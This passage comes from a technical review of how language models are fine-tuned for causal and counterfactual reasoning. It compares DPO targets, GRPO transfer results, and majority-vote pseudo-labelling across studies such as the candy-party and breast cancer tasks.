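Every training and test question includes all the rules. Only the supposition and the guest asked about can be new, so a model that had learned to apply stated rules would handle all five forms easily.

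### Why a direct path causes trouble

Maasch and colleagues apply the same terms, inductive and deductive, to reasoning about causal quantities. Inductive reasoning means working out a whole from its parts, and deductive reasoning means recovering one part from the whole and the other parts. For example, in the plain chain, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from the measurement section is 1/2 from Anna to Bill and 2/3 from Bill to Cory. The inductive step is to multiply these to get 1/3 from Anna to Cory, and the deductive step is to divide 1/3 by 1/2 to recover the 2/3 from Bill to Cory.

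With the direct path, the PNS from Anna to Cory rises to 2/3, because Cory's happiness depends only on his own candies when Anna is unhappy. The same division now gives 4/3 for the PNS from Bill to Cory, which is impossible for a probability. The true value is 4/9.

A learner that saw only the outcomes in the cause-based training data couldn't tell Cory's real rule from a simpler one that ignores Bill, in which Cory is happy if Anna is or if he gets at least 9 candies. Every supposition in that data is about Anna, and whenever Anna is happy, Bill is too. The two rules give different results only when Anna is happy and Bill isn't, which never happens unless someone intervenes on Bill. The test includes that intervention, and the simpler rule would give the wrong counterfactual answer at 4 in 9 parties. Effect-based deduction doesn't have this problem, because its training data includes B →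 C and therefore interventions on Bill.

Cause-based deduction with a direct path was the hardest of Hüyük and colleagues' candy-party tests, which they attribute to the missing interventions. No training method clearly improved on the untrained model in this test, although deduction worked reasonably well without the direct path.

That is, they treat the model as if it had to infer Cory's rule from examples, when the question states it. The errors also follow the wrong pattern. At this party Bill is unhappy only when Anna is, and cheering him up then has no effect on Cory. A model that ignored Bill would therefore judge sufficiency perfectly and make mistakes only about necessity. Instead, the fine-tuned models got better at judging necessity and worse at judging sufficiency.

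A cruder shortcut fits these results better. Whenever a training question supposes that Anna is happy, the right answer is "yes", because her happiness is enough to make both Bill and Cory happy. A model could therefore learn to say "yes" whenever a question supposes that someone is happy. This also works for questions about Bill in the plain chain, which has no direct path. When the direct path is added, supposing that Bill is happy leaves Cory happy only if he has at least 9 candies, which is one time in three. The shortcut would therefore succeed in the plain chain and fail with the direct path, without any causal reasoning in either case. This explanation is a guess that nobody has tested, but the possibility makes good deductive results in the plain chain weak evidence of deduction.

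### Other results from the candy party

Induction transferred best in the candy puzzles. Hüyük and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which covers both the tested cause and the tested effect, though never together.

Training on the same cause or the same effect as in the test improved necessity judgements, especially when the effect was the same, but did not improve sufficiency judgements. Hüyük and colleagues attribute this improvement to recall. A factual question doesn't mention the cause, so when the effect is the same, the test repeats a factual question used in training.

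They add that only necessity benefited because a model can dismiss most contexts as irrelevant to necessity once it knows that the effect didn't occur. But the effect does occur in most contexts, since Dave is happy at 58% of parties and Cory at 67%. A simpler explanation is that the cause is usually present. Anna is happy at 75% of parties and Bill at 58%, so most factual mistakes affect a verdict on necessity, and fixing them mainly helps necessity.

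Their account of the two deductive forms is more convincing. In the plain chain, both forms worked about equally well, but the cause-based form was slightly better on sufficiency and the effect-based form on necessity. In the cause-based form, the model never sees anyone intervene on Bill, but making Anna happy always makes Bill happy, so training indirectly shows what happens when Bill becomes happy. Making Anna unhappy doesn't reliably make Bill unhappy, so it is harder to learn what happens when Bill becomes unhappy.

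In the effect-based form, the model is trained on Cory's mood and has to judge Bill's. If Cory becomes unhappy when Anna does, Bill must have become unhappy too, since a happy Bill would have kept Cory happy. But if Anna cheers up, Cory may already be happy because of his own candies, and then Bill's mood can't be inferred from Cory's.

### Scores on the more realistic problems

For breast cancer, the power line and the file download, Hüyük and colleagues again divide each average error rate by the untrained model's, then average these ratios to get a score. A score above 1 means training made the model worse.

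| Form of transfer | Supervised, both types | Correctness DPO | Consistency DPO | Tasks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 | Breast cancer, power line |
| Same effect | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | Breast cancer, power line |
| Inductive | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 | Power line, size → time |
| Deductive, cause-based | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | Breast cancer, restart → time |
| Deductive, effect-based | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 | Size → restart |

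Each score is based on at most two tasks, and those in the last row are based on only one. That row also seems to use the wrong baseline. Its scores match error rates divided by 53.1%, the untrained model's error rate on restart → time, but the untrained model's error rate on size → restart was 50.7%. With the right baseline, the scores become 0.94 for supervised training, 1.00 for correctness DPO and 0.80 for consistency DPO. Correctness DPO therefore gained nothing from this form of training.

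Hüyük and colleagues conclude that consistency feedback gives lower error and inconsistency rates in most forms of transfer. Consistency DPO does better than correctness DPO in three of the five forms, but its lead is only 0.02 for the same effect and 0.01 for cause-based deduction. Its only large lead is in the last row, which covers a single task. Across the nine tests behind the table, consistency DPO had the lower average error in four and correctness DPO in five. Supervised training beat both in five of the nine. The inconsistency rates favour the same DPO run as the error rates in every row, so they don't strengthen the case for the consistency target.

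The spread over the five repeats is as hard to interpret here as in the in-domain results. If the published numbers are variances of fractions multiplied by 100, only one of the nine differences between the two DPO runs is more than twice its standard error. That difference is in the same-cause result for breast cancer, where consistency DPO did worse.

Transfer succeeded in the same-effect, inductive and cause-based deductive forms, where the tested effect was already an effect in training, so the model had been trained on the factual question. It had not been trained on that question in the same-cause and effect-based forms, which Hüyük and colleagues name as the two exceptions to successful transfer.

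### Worse than guessing about breast cancer

Nearly all the increase in error from same-cause training is in breast cancer treatment. The untrained model's average error there was 26.3%. It rose to 32.1% after supervised training, 58.8% after correctness DPO and 76.5% after consistency DPO. On the power line, the average error in all three runs was between 22.0% and 25.0%, close to the untrained model's 21.8%.

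Consistency DPO got 80% of the factual questions about breast cancer wrong. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, and always giving the same answer would give between 44% and 56%, depending on the treatment. A model can only be wrong this often if it has learned something about the patients. Reversing all its factual answers would give an error rate of 20%, lower than the 24% before training.

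The problem has two effects, surgery and therapy, so in the same-cause test a model is trained on one treatment and tested on the other. Under the rules, the right answers for the two treatments are opposite for about 97% of patients. The rest, who have a small tumour, affected lymph nodes and no hormone receptors, get neither treatment. The two factual prompts contain the same long list of rules and the same patient, and differ in only one word. A model that learned the right answers for one treatment and gave the same answers for the other would be wrong almost every time.

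The counterfactual answers also fit the carry-over explanation well. Consistency DPO has a necessity inconsistency rate of 71% in this test, so the cause must be present in at least 71% of patients. Of the causes in the problem, only a tumour larger than 1 cm is that common. When a question switches the size of the tumour, more patients fall into the group that gets neither treatment, and the right answers about surgery and therapy are opposite for only 85% of patients. A model that learned its training answers perfectly and carried them over would therefore be wrong on 97% of factual questions and 85% of counterfactual ones. The actual error rates for consistency DPO were 80% and 73%, lower by a similar proportion.

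Carrying over answers is a weaker explanation for correctness DPO. It can account for only part of that run's failure, because the run got 54% of factual questions and 64% of counterfactual questions wrong.

Work on how fine-tuning spreads between prompts makes the explanation more plausible. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for how one small update on a prompt x changes the answer to another prompt x′:

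change in log π(answer to x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores for each possible token on x. K measures how much a parameter change for x also moves the scores on x′, and A converts scores into log probabilities. The formula applies directly to the first token of an answer, which here is usually "Yes" or "No". For two prompts that differ in one word, K is probably large, so making "Yes" more likely for therapy would also make it more likely for surgery. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* proposes a similar explanation for some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

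It is less clear why consistency DPO declined most. It may have learned the trained treatment better than correctness DPO did, and so had more to carry over, but this does not explain why supervised training carried over the least despite doing best in-domain, with under 1% of answers wrong. One possible reason is that supervised training changes the model less as the model becomes nearly certain of the right answer, while DPO at the usual settings keeps changing the model long after it ranks a pair correctly. The written answers may also have named the treatment more often than Phi-3 mini's own short replies did.

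An easy direct test would be to ask each fine-tuned model about both treatments for the same patients and count how often it gives the same answer for both. The few patients who get neither treatment would be especially useful, because carried-over answers would be right for them and wrong for almost everyone else.

This kind of failure can happen in fewer cases with the power line. A fault can't be both line-to-line and line-to-ground, but it can be neither, so a "no" learned for one type can also be right for the other.

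### Mostly better factual answers

The next table covers the six tests in which the model had been trained on the factual question. Each cell gives the factual error rate, then the counterfactual error rate, in percent.

| Test | Before training | Supervised, both types | Correctness DPO | Consistency DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect, breast cancer | 23.6 / 28.9 | 1.5 / 20.4 | 3.0 / 22.4 | 2.2 / 22.8 |
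| Same effect, power line | 16.4 / 27.1 | 1.0 / 26.4 | 2.3 / 34.3 | 1.5 / 33.0 |
| Inductive, power line | 16.4 / 27.1 | 1.4 / 20.3 | 2.9 / 22.2 | 2.3 / 26.2 |
| Inductive, size → time | 47.4 / 26.3 | 24.3 / 27.1 | 16.1 / 26.9 | 22.2 / 29.9 |
| Cause-based, breast cancer | 23.6 / 28.9 | 1.3 / 22.4 | 4.3 / 24.4 | 5.1 / 25.2 |
| Cause-based, restart → time | 47.4 / 58.8 | 25.4 / 53.6 | 24.3 / 38.6 | 16.0 / 40.5 |

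Factual errors fell sharply on all six tests. Counterfactual errors fell by more than ten points only on restart → time, where the untrained model had done worse than chance. On the other five tests, they changed little or rose. The good transfer scores therefore come mainly from factual questions that the model had trained on, and improvement on those does not count as transfer.

Even the modest counterfactual gains on breast cancer don't show that the models followed the supposition. The pattern of errors suggests that the tested effect is surgery. Switching the tumour size changes whether a patient gets surgery under the rules in about 26% of cases. A model that knew the right factual answer and repeated it would get about 26% of the counterfactual questions wrong, not far from the 20% to 25% in the table.

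Repetition looks even more likely because, in all three same-effect runs, one of the four inconsistency rates is between 19.6% and 19.9% and barely varies over the five repeats. The models seem to fail on the same fifth of patients each time. These are probably the patients with a large tumour who don't get surgery but would if the tumour were small. They make up 22% of patients under the rules.

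Induction on the power line is a partial exception. Supervised training cut the counterfactual error from 27.1% to 20.3%, and correctness DPO cut it to 22.2%, but consistency DPO hardly changed it. Correctness DPO did much worse when it trained on the tested relationship itself, with a counterfactual error of 33.5%. Inductive training uses two relationships with 100 contexts each, twice as much data as the in-domain run. This may explain some of the difference, though the in-domain result was itself oddly poor.

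Consistency DPO has its largest lead over correctness DPO on effect-based deduction, where the model had not practised the factual question. On size → restart, the consistency-trained model got 31.1% of factual and 50.3% of counterfactual questions wrong, against 39.5% and 61.7% for correctness DPO. The counterfactual question is whether a file twice the size would cause a restart, and the untrained model got it wrong 51.1% of the time. Even in this best transfer result for the consistency target, the model does no better than random guessing on counterfactuals, while always answering "yes" would have been wrong only 20% of the time.

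### Training on facts alone

Hüyük and colleagues also ran the transfer tests on factual-only DPO with twice the contexts, which trains on as many questions as correctness DPO. If training on counterfactuals teaches a skill that transfers, this control should do clearly worse than correctness DPO.

| Form of transfer | Correctness DPO | Consistency DPO | Factual-only DPO, twice the contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
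| Same cause | 1.62 | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Same effect | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Inductive | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Deductive, cause-based | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Deductive, effect-based | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The control clearly beats consistency DPO on cause-based deduction and roughly ties with it on effect-based deduction. These are the only two forms where consistency DPO beat both correctness DPO and supervised training, so training without counterfactuals can roughly match or beat its best transfer results. Of the five forms, consistency DPO clearly beats the control only on induction, where correctness DPO does better than both.

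The control is trained on more distinct patients and files, but this can't explain factual-only DPO's lower error on restart → time. Its average error there was 17.7% with the ordinary number of contexts and 19.8% with twice as many, compared with 28.2% for consistency DPO and 31.5% for correctness DPO.

Most of the gap comes from the counterfactual questions. The control got 22.9% of them wrong without having practised any, while correctness DPO got 38.6% wrong and consistency DPO 40.5%. Counterfactual practice seems to have hurt accuracy here. The inconsistency rates suggest that it led the models to misjudge sufficiency more often for files under 200 GB, which don't trigger a restart. For these files, the control got the sufficiency verdict wrong 11% of the time, compared with 38% for correctness DPO and 42% for consistency DPO.

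A wrong verdict on these files is nearly always a false "yes", because the downloads never take more than 120 minutes without a restart and rarely do with one. The counterfactual training questions were about files twice the size, for which the right answer was "yes" about four times in five. The models may have learned to lean towards "yes" whenever a question about Carla's download begins with a supposition. If so, this is a milder form of the carry-over seen in breast cancer treatment.

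## Transfer of counterfactual reasoning under supervised and reinforcement learning

Hüyük and colleagues compared correctness and causal consistency as targets under DPO and saw little transfer of counterfactual skill with either. Later researchers have mostly kept the simplest target, a reward for each right answer, and compared training methods instead. We can learn from their studies whether correctness alone is enough for a model to use what it has learned on new problems, but not which target is better, because none of them rewards causal consistency.

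### How GRPO relates to correctness DPO

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, say 24.
2. A program gives each right answer 1 point and each wrong answer 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average. If 6 of the 24 are right, each right answer ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.
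4. Training makes answers with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then answers the next questions.

In its simplest form, GRPO first updates the model in the same direction as correctness DPO. If k of n answers are right, the correctness target puts each right answer in n − k pairs and each wrong one in k pairs. GRPO weights each right answer by (n − k)/n and each wrong one by −k/n, which gives the same proportions. The two methods diverge after the first update because GRPO draws new answers from the changing model, while Hüyük and colleagues sampled answers only once.

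### From short programs to loops and word problems

*Executable Counterfactuals* compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on small computer programs that take a known input x and a hidden whole number r. Suppose a program returns x + r if r is below 5 and x × r otherwise, and it returned 19 when x was 16. To say what it would have returned if x had been 20, the model has to work out that r is 3 and answer 23. In many of the paper's problems, several values of r fit, and the model must list every possible result.

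The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 5,500 problems that used only if-else rules. In the supervised runs, the models imitated worked solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Under GRPO, they wrote their own reasoning, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The tests also included longer programs, programs with three hidden numbers, and programs with while loops, which repeat a step until a condition fails. Each cell gives the percentage of fully correct answers before training, after supervised training and after GRPO.

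| Model size | Same kind as in training | Longer programs | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.3 / 44.4 / 20.2 | 12.8 / 32.0 / 39.6 | 7.4 / 20.7 / 25.2 | 0.8 / 2.4 / 4.2 |
| 3 billion | 11.8 / 53.2 / 55.2 | 16.7 / 34.7 / 39.3 | 11.1 / 21.6 / 35.9 | 2.7 / 2.2 / 10.5 |
| 7 billion | 13.9 / 59.0 / 67.8 | 28.2 / 41.7 / 58.3 | 17.9 / 23.3 / 36.3 | 3.3 / 2.1 / 8.1 |

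GRPO did better than supervised training on every new kind of program at every model size. Supervised training did better only with the smallest model on the kind of program used in training. It made the two larger models slightly worse on while loops, although the model they were trained to imitate solves 63% of those problems. The paper's text also says supervised training fails on programs with three hidden numbers, but the published scores on those programs rose at all three model sizes. GRPO had only modest success with while loops, since the 7-billion-parameter model still gets 92% of those problems wrong.

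The most distant test was school maths. In one problem, six catering trays cost $353.88 at $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unstated service fee per tray, and the model has to work out what eleven would have cost. The untrained models solved 9%, 22% and 39% of such problems, from smallest to largest. GRPO on code improved all three models, and the larger ones gained more. Supervised training on code didn't transfer to these problems.

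o4-mini also rated each solution's plan separately from its calculations. The GRPO models got the best planning ratings on all four kinds of program because they usually worked out the hidden number first and then recomputed the result. On programs with loops and on those with several hidden numbers, they often followed the right plan but made arithmetic errors. But the rating instructions give top marks to exactly this plan, so a solution that found the answer by trying every value would have scored badly.

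### Between kinds of causal question

In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between three kinds of question about probabilities. Each question describes a random network of ten on-off variables and lists all the probabilities that govern it. An association question asks how likely one variable is to be on, given the observed state of another. An intervention question asks how likely it is to be on if someone sets the state of the other variable. A counterfactual question combines an observation with an intervention. An answer counts as right only if its probabilities are within 0.01 of the true ones.

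Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions of one kind and tested them on other kinds. The models wrote out their reasoning under GRPO, while the main supervised runs taught them to answer immediately. The researchers also did a supervised run that trained the 7-billion model on its own reasoning, using 32 solutions it wrote to each training question and keeping only those with the right final answer. The table gives the 7-billion model's accuracy in percent. The "before training" column shows its accuracy with written reasoning.

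| Trained on → tested on | Before training | Supervised, answer only | Supervised, own reasoning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association → intervention | 51.0 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 87.5 |
| Counterfactual → intervention | 51.0 | 60.1 | 75.8 | 86.3 |
| Intervention → association | 18.6 | 34.7 | 42.1 | 39.7 |
| Counterfactual → association | 18.6 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 40.9 |
| Association → counterfactual | 7.3 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 14.7 |
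| Intervention → counterfactual | 7.3 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 12.5 |

GRPO transferred best in five of the six rows. On intervention questions, it came close to the 90.4% the model reached when trained directly on them.

However, much of GRPO's lead over the answer-only runs existed before training. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model got 51% of intervention questions right when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 14% when it had to answer immediately. Answer-only training on association questions therefore improved on its starting point by 46 points, more than GRPO's 37. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model got 89% of intervention questions right when it wrote out its reasoning, while answer-only training never got that model above about 70%.

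No model of any size, trained by any method, answered more than about 18% of the counterfactual questions correctly, even after training on them. The standard solution uses two copies of the causal network, one for what happened and one for the supposition, with the same chance events in both. Lu and colleagues read samples of the models' reasoning and found no attempt at this, before or after training. A prompt that explained the method hardly helped. Yet training with GRPO on the counterfactual questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on intervention questions from 51% to 86%. The skill that transferred was probably calculating with probabilities, not counterfactual reasoning.

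Lu and colleagues also gave the models trained on counterfactual questions much simpler ones, with three or four variables and fixed rules instead of probabilities. In one, a variable is on if either of two others is on. The model is told that one of those two is off and has to say what would happen if someone switched off the other. Of all the tests in this section, this one most resembles the candy party.

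| Model size | GRPO, written reasoning: before → after | Supervised, answer only: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 40.5 → 64.1 | 47.1 → 48.7 |
| 7 billion | 67.5 → 84.9 | 43.0 → 61.1 |
| 32 billion | 99.0 → 99.7 | 81.4 → 70.6 |

The gain for the 3-billion-parameter model is surprising, because GRPO had made it much less likely to attempt the calculation on the harder questions. The share of its solutions that did not try to sum over the other variables rose from 40% or less to at least 80% on all three kinds of question. Lu and colleagues suggest that its attempts had succeeded too rarely to earn much reward. On those questions, GRPO transferred better than supervised training in some cases and worse in others at this size, and its clear advantage began at 7 billion parameters.

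### DPO among five methods

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, compared five methods, including DPO. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to calculate seven causal quantities, including the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. A short supervised stage first raised accuracy from 27.2% to 51.0%. From there, DPO reached only 52.4% and further supervised training 70.2%, while two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 92.1% and 93.5%. When another model reworded the test questions, the two reinforcement learning methods still averaged 85.7%.

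DPO's poor result here is weak evidence against the correctness target, because Chen and colleagues built their pairs very differently from Hüyük and colleagues. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote both answers in every pair. It had a step-by-step solution to follow for the preferred answer and no help with the rejected one. If it kept getting the unaided answer right, the researchers used a wordy or badly organised solution as the rejected one. The pairs therefore contained none of the trained model's own mistakes, and some compared two right answers.

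### What could explain the better transfer

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the effect of fresh samples on maths problems. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, always pairing a right answer with a wrong one, and varied how often they updated the model that generated the answers. Accuracy on the Math500 test set rose from 47.4% to 53.7% when all the answers came from the model before DPO training, and to 58.9% when the generating model was updated every 100 steps. Updating it at every step brought no further gain, and GRPO did about as well. Fresh samples therefore nearly doubled the improvement with the same target and loss. A similar effect could turn a modest transfer result into a good one, but stale samples alone seem less likely to explain why Phi-3 mini did worse than guessing on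 breast cancer treatment.

The lack of written reasoning is a more likely explanation for that failure. Phi-3 mini had to answer almost immediately, so it could learn which word went with which patient without using the rules. A model that writes out the rule for surgery before applying it would be less likely to reuse its answers about therapy. In the first four rows of the table for the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised training on the model's own reasoning beat answer-only training by 7 to 16 points. GRPO added another 10 to 17 points in three of those rows. We can't credit all of that gain to fresh samples, because GRPO, like DPO, also learns from wrong solutions, which the supervised run discarded.

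Size alone probably matters less. Phi-3 mini is only slightly larger than the model that gave Lu and colleagues mixed results, but GRPO improved even the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Executable Counterfactuals*. A small model's main disadvantage may be that it rarely answers hard questions correctly, since GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

The variety of training problems could matter as much as any of these differences. Hüyük and colleagues trained each model on a single problem with fixed rules, while the other studies used thousands of different programs or many random networks. A model can do well under fixed rules by memorising which patients get which treatment, but it has to read the rules if they change from question to question. Nobody has tested the effect of variety separately, for example by running correctness DPO on thousands of different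 puzzles.

Correctness was the target throughout, so transfer doesn't require a special reward for causal consistency, though one might still help. GRPO would test this more fairly than DPO did, because it uses the size of each score, while DPO pairs keep only the order. Researchers could reward the same dialogues once by the consistency score and once by the number of right answers, then compare the results on new causes and effects.

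The difference may be small. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chat prompts, scored by a reward model, improved performance on maths and code nearly as much as training on maths with checked answers. If causal questions behave similarly, reinforcement learning on almost anything might have produced some of the gains described above. Neither *Executable Counterfactuals* nor Lu and colleagues included a run on unrelated problems, which would have shown how much of the gains arose this way.

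Evidence from other subjects is mixed. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models that learned to find mathematical counterexamples also improved on four other maths benchmarks, and this improvement came from the reinforcement stage, not from imitation. But in *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), GRPO on one set of programming problems lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on another set by 4.2 percentage points.

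### How well current models answer counterfactual questions

Phi-3 mini's error rates are a poor guide to those of models in use today. Even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 2024, answered 99% of simple yes-or-no counterfactuals with fixed rules correctly without any causal training.

Questions with hidden facts are harder. The background section's scores below 50% for o4-mini and QwQ-32B apply only to programs with three hidden numbers, where o4-mini got 42% fully right. On the other three kinds of program, it got between 74% and 90%. Claude 4 Sonnet did better than o4-mini with three hidden numbers, but got only between 47% and 61% across all four kinds.

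The newest evaluation, *The Illusion of What If* from August 2026, contains 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.3, while three Chinese models scored between 52 and 55. Stronger models have come out since.

The questions have no single right answer, and another model, GPT-5.4, marked the responses. Half the score is the share of causal links in an answer that the answer's own text clearly supports, and the other half comes from a list of points that a good answer should cover. The scores are therefore not accuracy rates, and GPT-5.5's 64.6 doesn't mean that it got a third of the questions wrong.

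In answers that scored below 60, the researchers found that the most common fault was a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its consequence. This affected about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60% to 70% of the other models'. Drifting away from the supposition, the fault most like a model repeating its factual answer about Dave, affected 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

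## Preferring answers that agree with each other, without an answer key

The correctness and causal-consistency targets both need a program that can determine what is true in each context. Nobody has such a program for most questions about causes, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. But a developer can compare a model's answers and prefer the ones that agree with each other. The usual argument is that mistakes tend to be random, so wrong solutions rarely reach the same answer.

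### Votes as preference labels

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, build DPO pairs by voting:

1. Sample eight step-by-step solutions to a problem and read off the final answers.
2. Drop the problem if no answer has at least four votes.
3. Prefer a solution with the most common answer to one with the least common answer.
4. Give the pair a weight that depends on the margin between the two.

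The weight and the loss are:

- w = (votes for the preferred answer − votes for the rejected answer) / number of solutions
- loss = w × [DPO loss − (α / length of preferred solution) × log π(preferred solution)]

The second term in the brackets is the one Pang and colleagues added to keep the preferred solution probable. Prasad and colleagues set α to 1.

Suppose five of eight solutions give the answer 18, two give 20 and one gives 24. The training pair has a solution with the answer 18 as the preferred response and the one with 24 as the rejected response. Its weight is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. Before training, the DPO loss is 0.69. If the preferred solution has an average log probability of −0.2 per token, the total loss is 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.2), or about 0.45. A split of seven to one would raise the weight to 0.75 and the loss to 0.67.

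If the true answer is 18, the label is right. If it is 20, both answers in the pair are wrong, and the extra term makes one of them more probable. The label is reversed only if the true answer is 24.

Yes-or-no questions have no such middle case, because the minority is right whenever the majority is wrong. Every mislabelled pair therefore trains the model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Votes on these questions are also often close. In the ten imagined dialogues from the section on building pairs, the factual answer was right six times and the counterfactual answer five times. Separate votes would give the factual pair a weight of 0.2 and the counterfactual pair a weight of zero. Voting on whole dialogues wouldn't help, because the two most common combinations of answers had three votes each, and a threshold of one half would discard this example.

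### Votes against true answers

Prasad and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3 8B for two rounds, drawing new solutions from the improved model for the second. They also had the instruction-tuned version write extra problems, which needed no answers. For comparison, they ran the method of Pang and colleagues, which uses true answers to choose the preferred solution. The table gives percent accuracy after each round on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Before this training, the model scored 41.2% on GSM8K and 14.5% on MATH.

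| Source of the training signal | GSM8K, round 1 / round 2 | MATH, round 1 / round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answers, supervised fine-tuning | 53.5 / 56.7 | 16.8 / 17.0 |
| Reward model, preference pairs | 48.7 / 50.1 | 18.1 / 18.1 |
| Votes, preference pairs | 61.0 / 63.9 | 17.4 / 19.7 |
| True answers, preference pairs | 61.4 / 64.3 | 18.6 / 20.3 |
| True answers where available, votes elsewhere | 63.6 / 66.6 | 19.9 / 20.5 |

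After two rounds, models trained using votes scored within a point on both tests of those trained using true answers, but the voting runs had some advantages. On GSM8K, the second voting round used about 6,500 problems, most of them newly written, while the run with true answers used 5,700. Although the training pairs needed no answer key, Prasad and colleagues chose the vote threshold and the best checkpoint by accuracy on about 800 problems with known answers.

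Some of the rise from 41.2% may also have little to do with reasoning. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so learning to end a solution with a clearly marked answer could raise its score under either kind of label.

The threshold matters more on MATH, where the model's answers vary more. Only about 600 of the 6,700 training problems had an answer with at least four votes. Keeping every problem gave pairs in which the preferred answers were right only 18 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. Requiring six votes raised that margin to 68 points but left fewer than 700 pairs, including those from the newly written problems. Accuracy after one round fell to 14.8%. Without the weighting, accuracy after one round was 2.5 points lower on GSM8K and 1.4 points lower on MATH.

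ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in which house and what they like. Its solutions aren't public, so Prasad and colleagues trained on the test puzzles themselves and on reworded versions. Llama-3 8B Instruct fully solved 11.6% of the puzzles before training, 17.0% after one round and 18.1% after two, slightly more than the 17.2% solved by the 70-billion-parameter version. Nearly all of the gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%, while on hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

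Vote counts tracked accuracy best on ZebraLogic, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH. This makes sense because a ZebraLogic solution is a whole grid, and two independent mistakes are very unlikely to produce the same wrong grid. Yes-or-no questions are the opposite extreme, because any two wrong answers agree.

The models also became more consistent with each round on all three datasets, meaning that a larger share of solutions gave the most common answer. Prasad and colleagues suggest that this reflects a combination of higher accuracy, the loss of variety that preference training causes, and single answers increasingly matching what a vote would have chosen. The GSM8K results fit the last explanation. Between the first and second rounds, single-answer accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while the accuracy of an eight-way vote fell slightly, from 71.5%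 to 71.1%. A third round added only 0.3 points to single-answer accuracy.

### When a majority can stand in for the truth

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority vote can pick a wrong answer. The model's most likely answer may be right but lose the vote by chance in a small sample, which more samples would fix. Or the most likely answer may be wrong, in which case collecting more preference pairs doesn't remove the error.

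Even so, training on votes often works nearly as well as training on true answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this happens because each update combines a batch of problems and changes parameters that all of them share. They used GRPO and gave 1 point to each answer that matched the majority. They found that a problem's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first training batch, 76 of the 256 problems had a wrong majority, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those.

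Wrong labels do little harm only if their effects are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues show that flipping each reward at random with probability ε shrinks the average update to 1 − 2ε of its size without changing its direction, so at 30% the update is 40% as large. They then flipped rewards by a rule based on the length of the solution, so that all the errors favoured the same kind of answer. They measured the cosine between the resulting update and the true one, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.29 with 20% of rewards flipped and negative with about 30%.

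By this standard, the causal problems in Hüyük and colleagues seem badly suited to voting. Every candy party has the same rules, so a model that overlooks one of them makes the same mistake wherever that rule matters. Similarly, the fine-tuned models in the breast cancer problem seemed to fail on the same fifth of patients in every repeat. Voting would mislabel those patients each time, and the errors would accumulate. This is a prediction, since nobody has trained on votes for these problems.

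The kind of answer also matters in reinforcement learning when solutions are rewarded for matching the majority answer. *TRUER* (2026) describes a "lucky hit" effect, in which many rewards are correct even though the majority answer is wrong. If three of eight solutions share one wrong number and the other five each give a different wrong number, those five correctly get no reward. Lucky hits can't happen with yes-or-no answers, because a wrong majority makes every reward wrong.

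Weak majorities are also riskier under the usual version of GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a share f of solutions match the majority, each of them then gets √((1 − f)/f). This value is 1.73 when a quarter of the solutions match and 0.58 when three quarters do, so each matching solution is reinforced more strongly when the majority is weaker. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving no positive reward unless the votes are concentrated on one answer. The weight in Prasad and colleagues' loss has a similar purpose, since it shrinks when the vote is close.

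### Collapse

Repeated training on votes can entrench an error. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) works out what would happen if each round ran to its optimum. If the majority answer has probability p, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model at the start of the round, its new probability is:

p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

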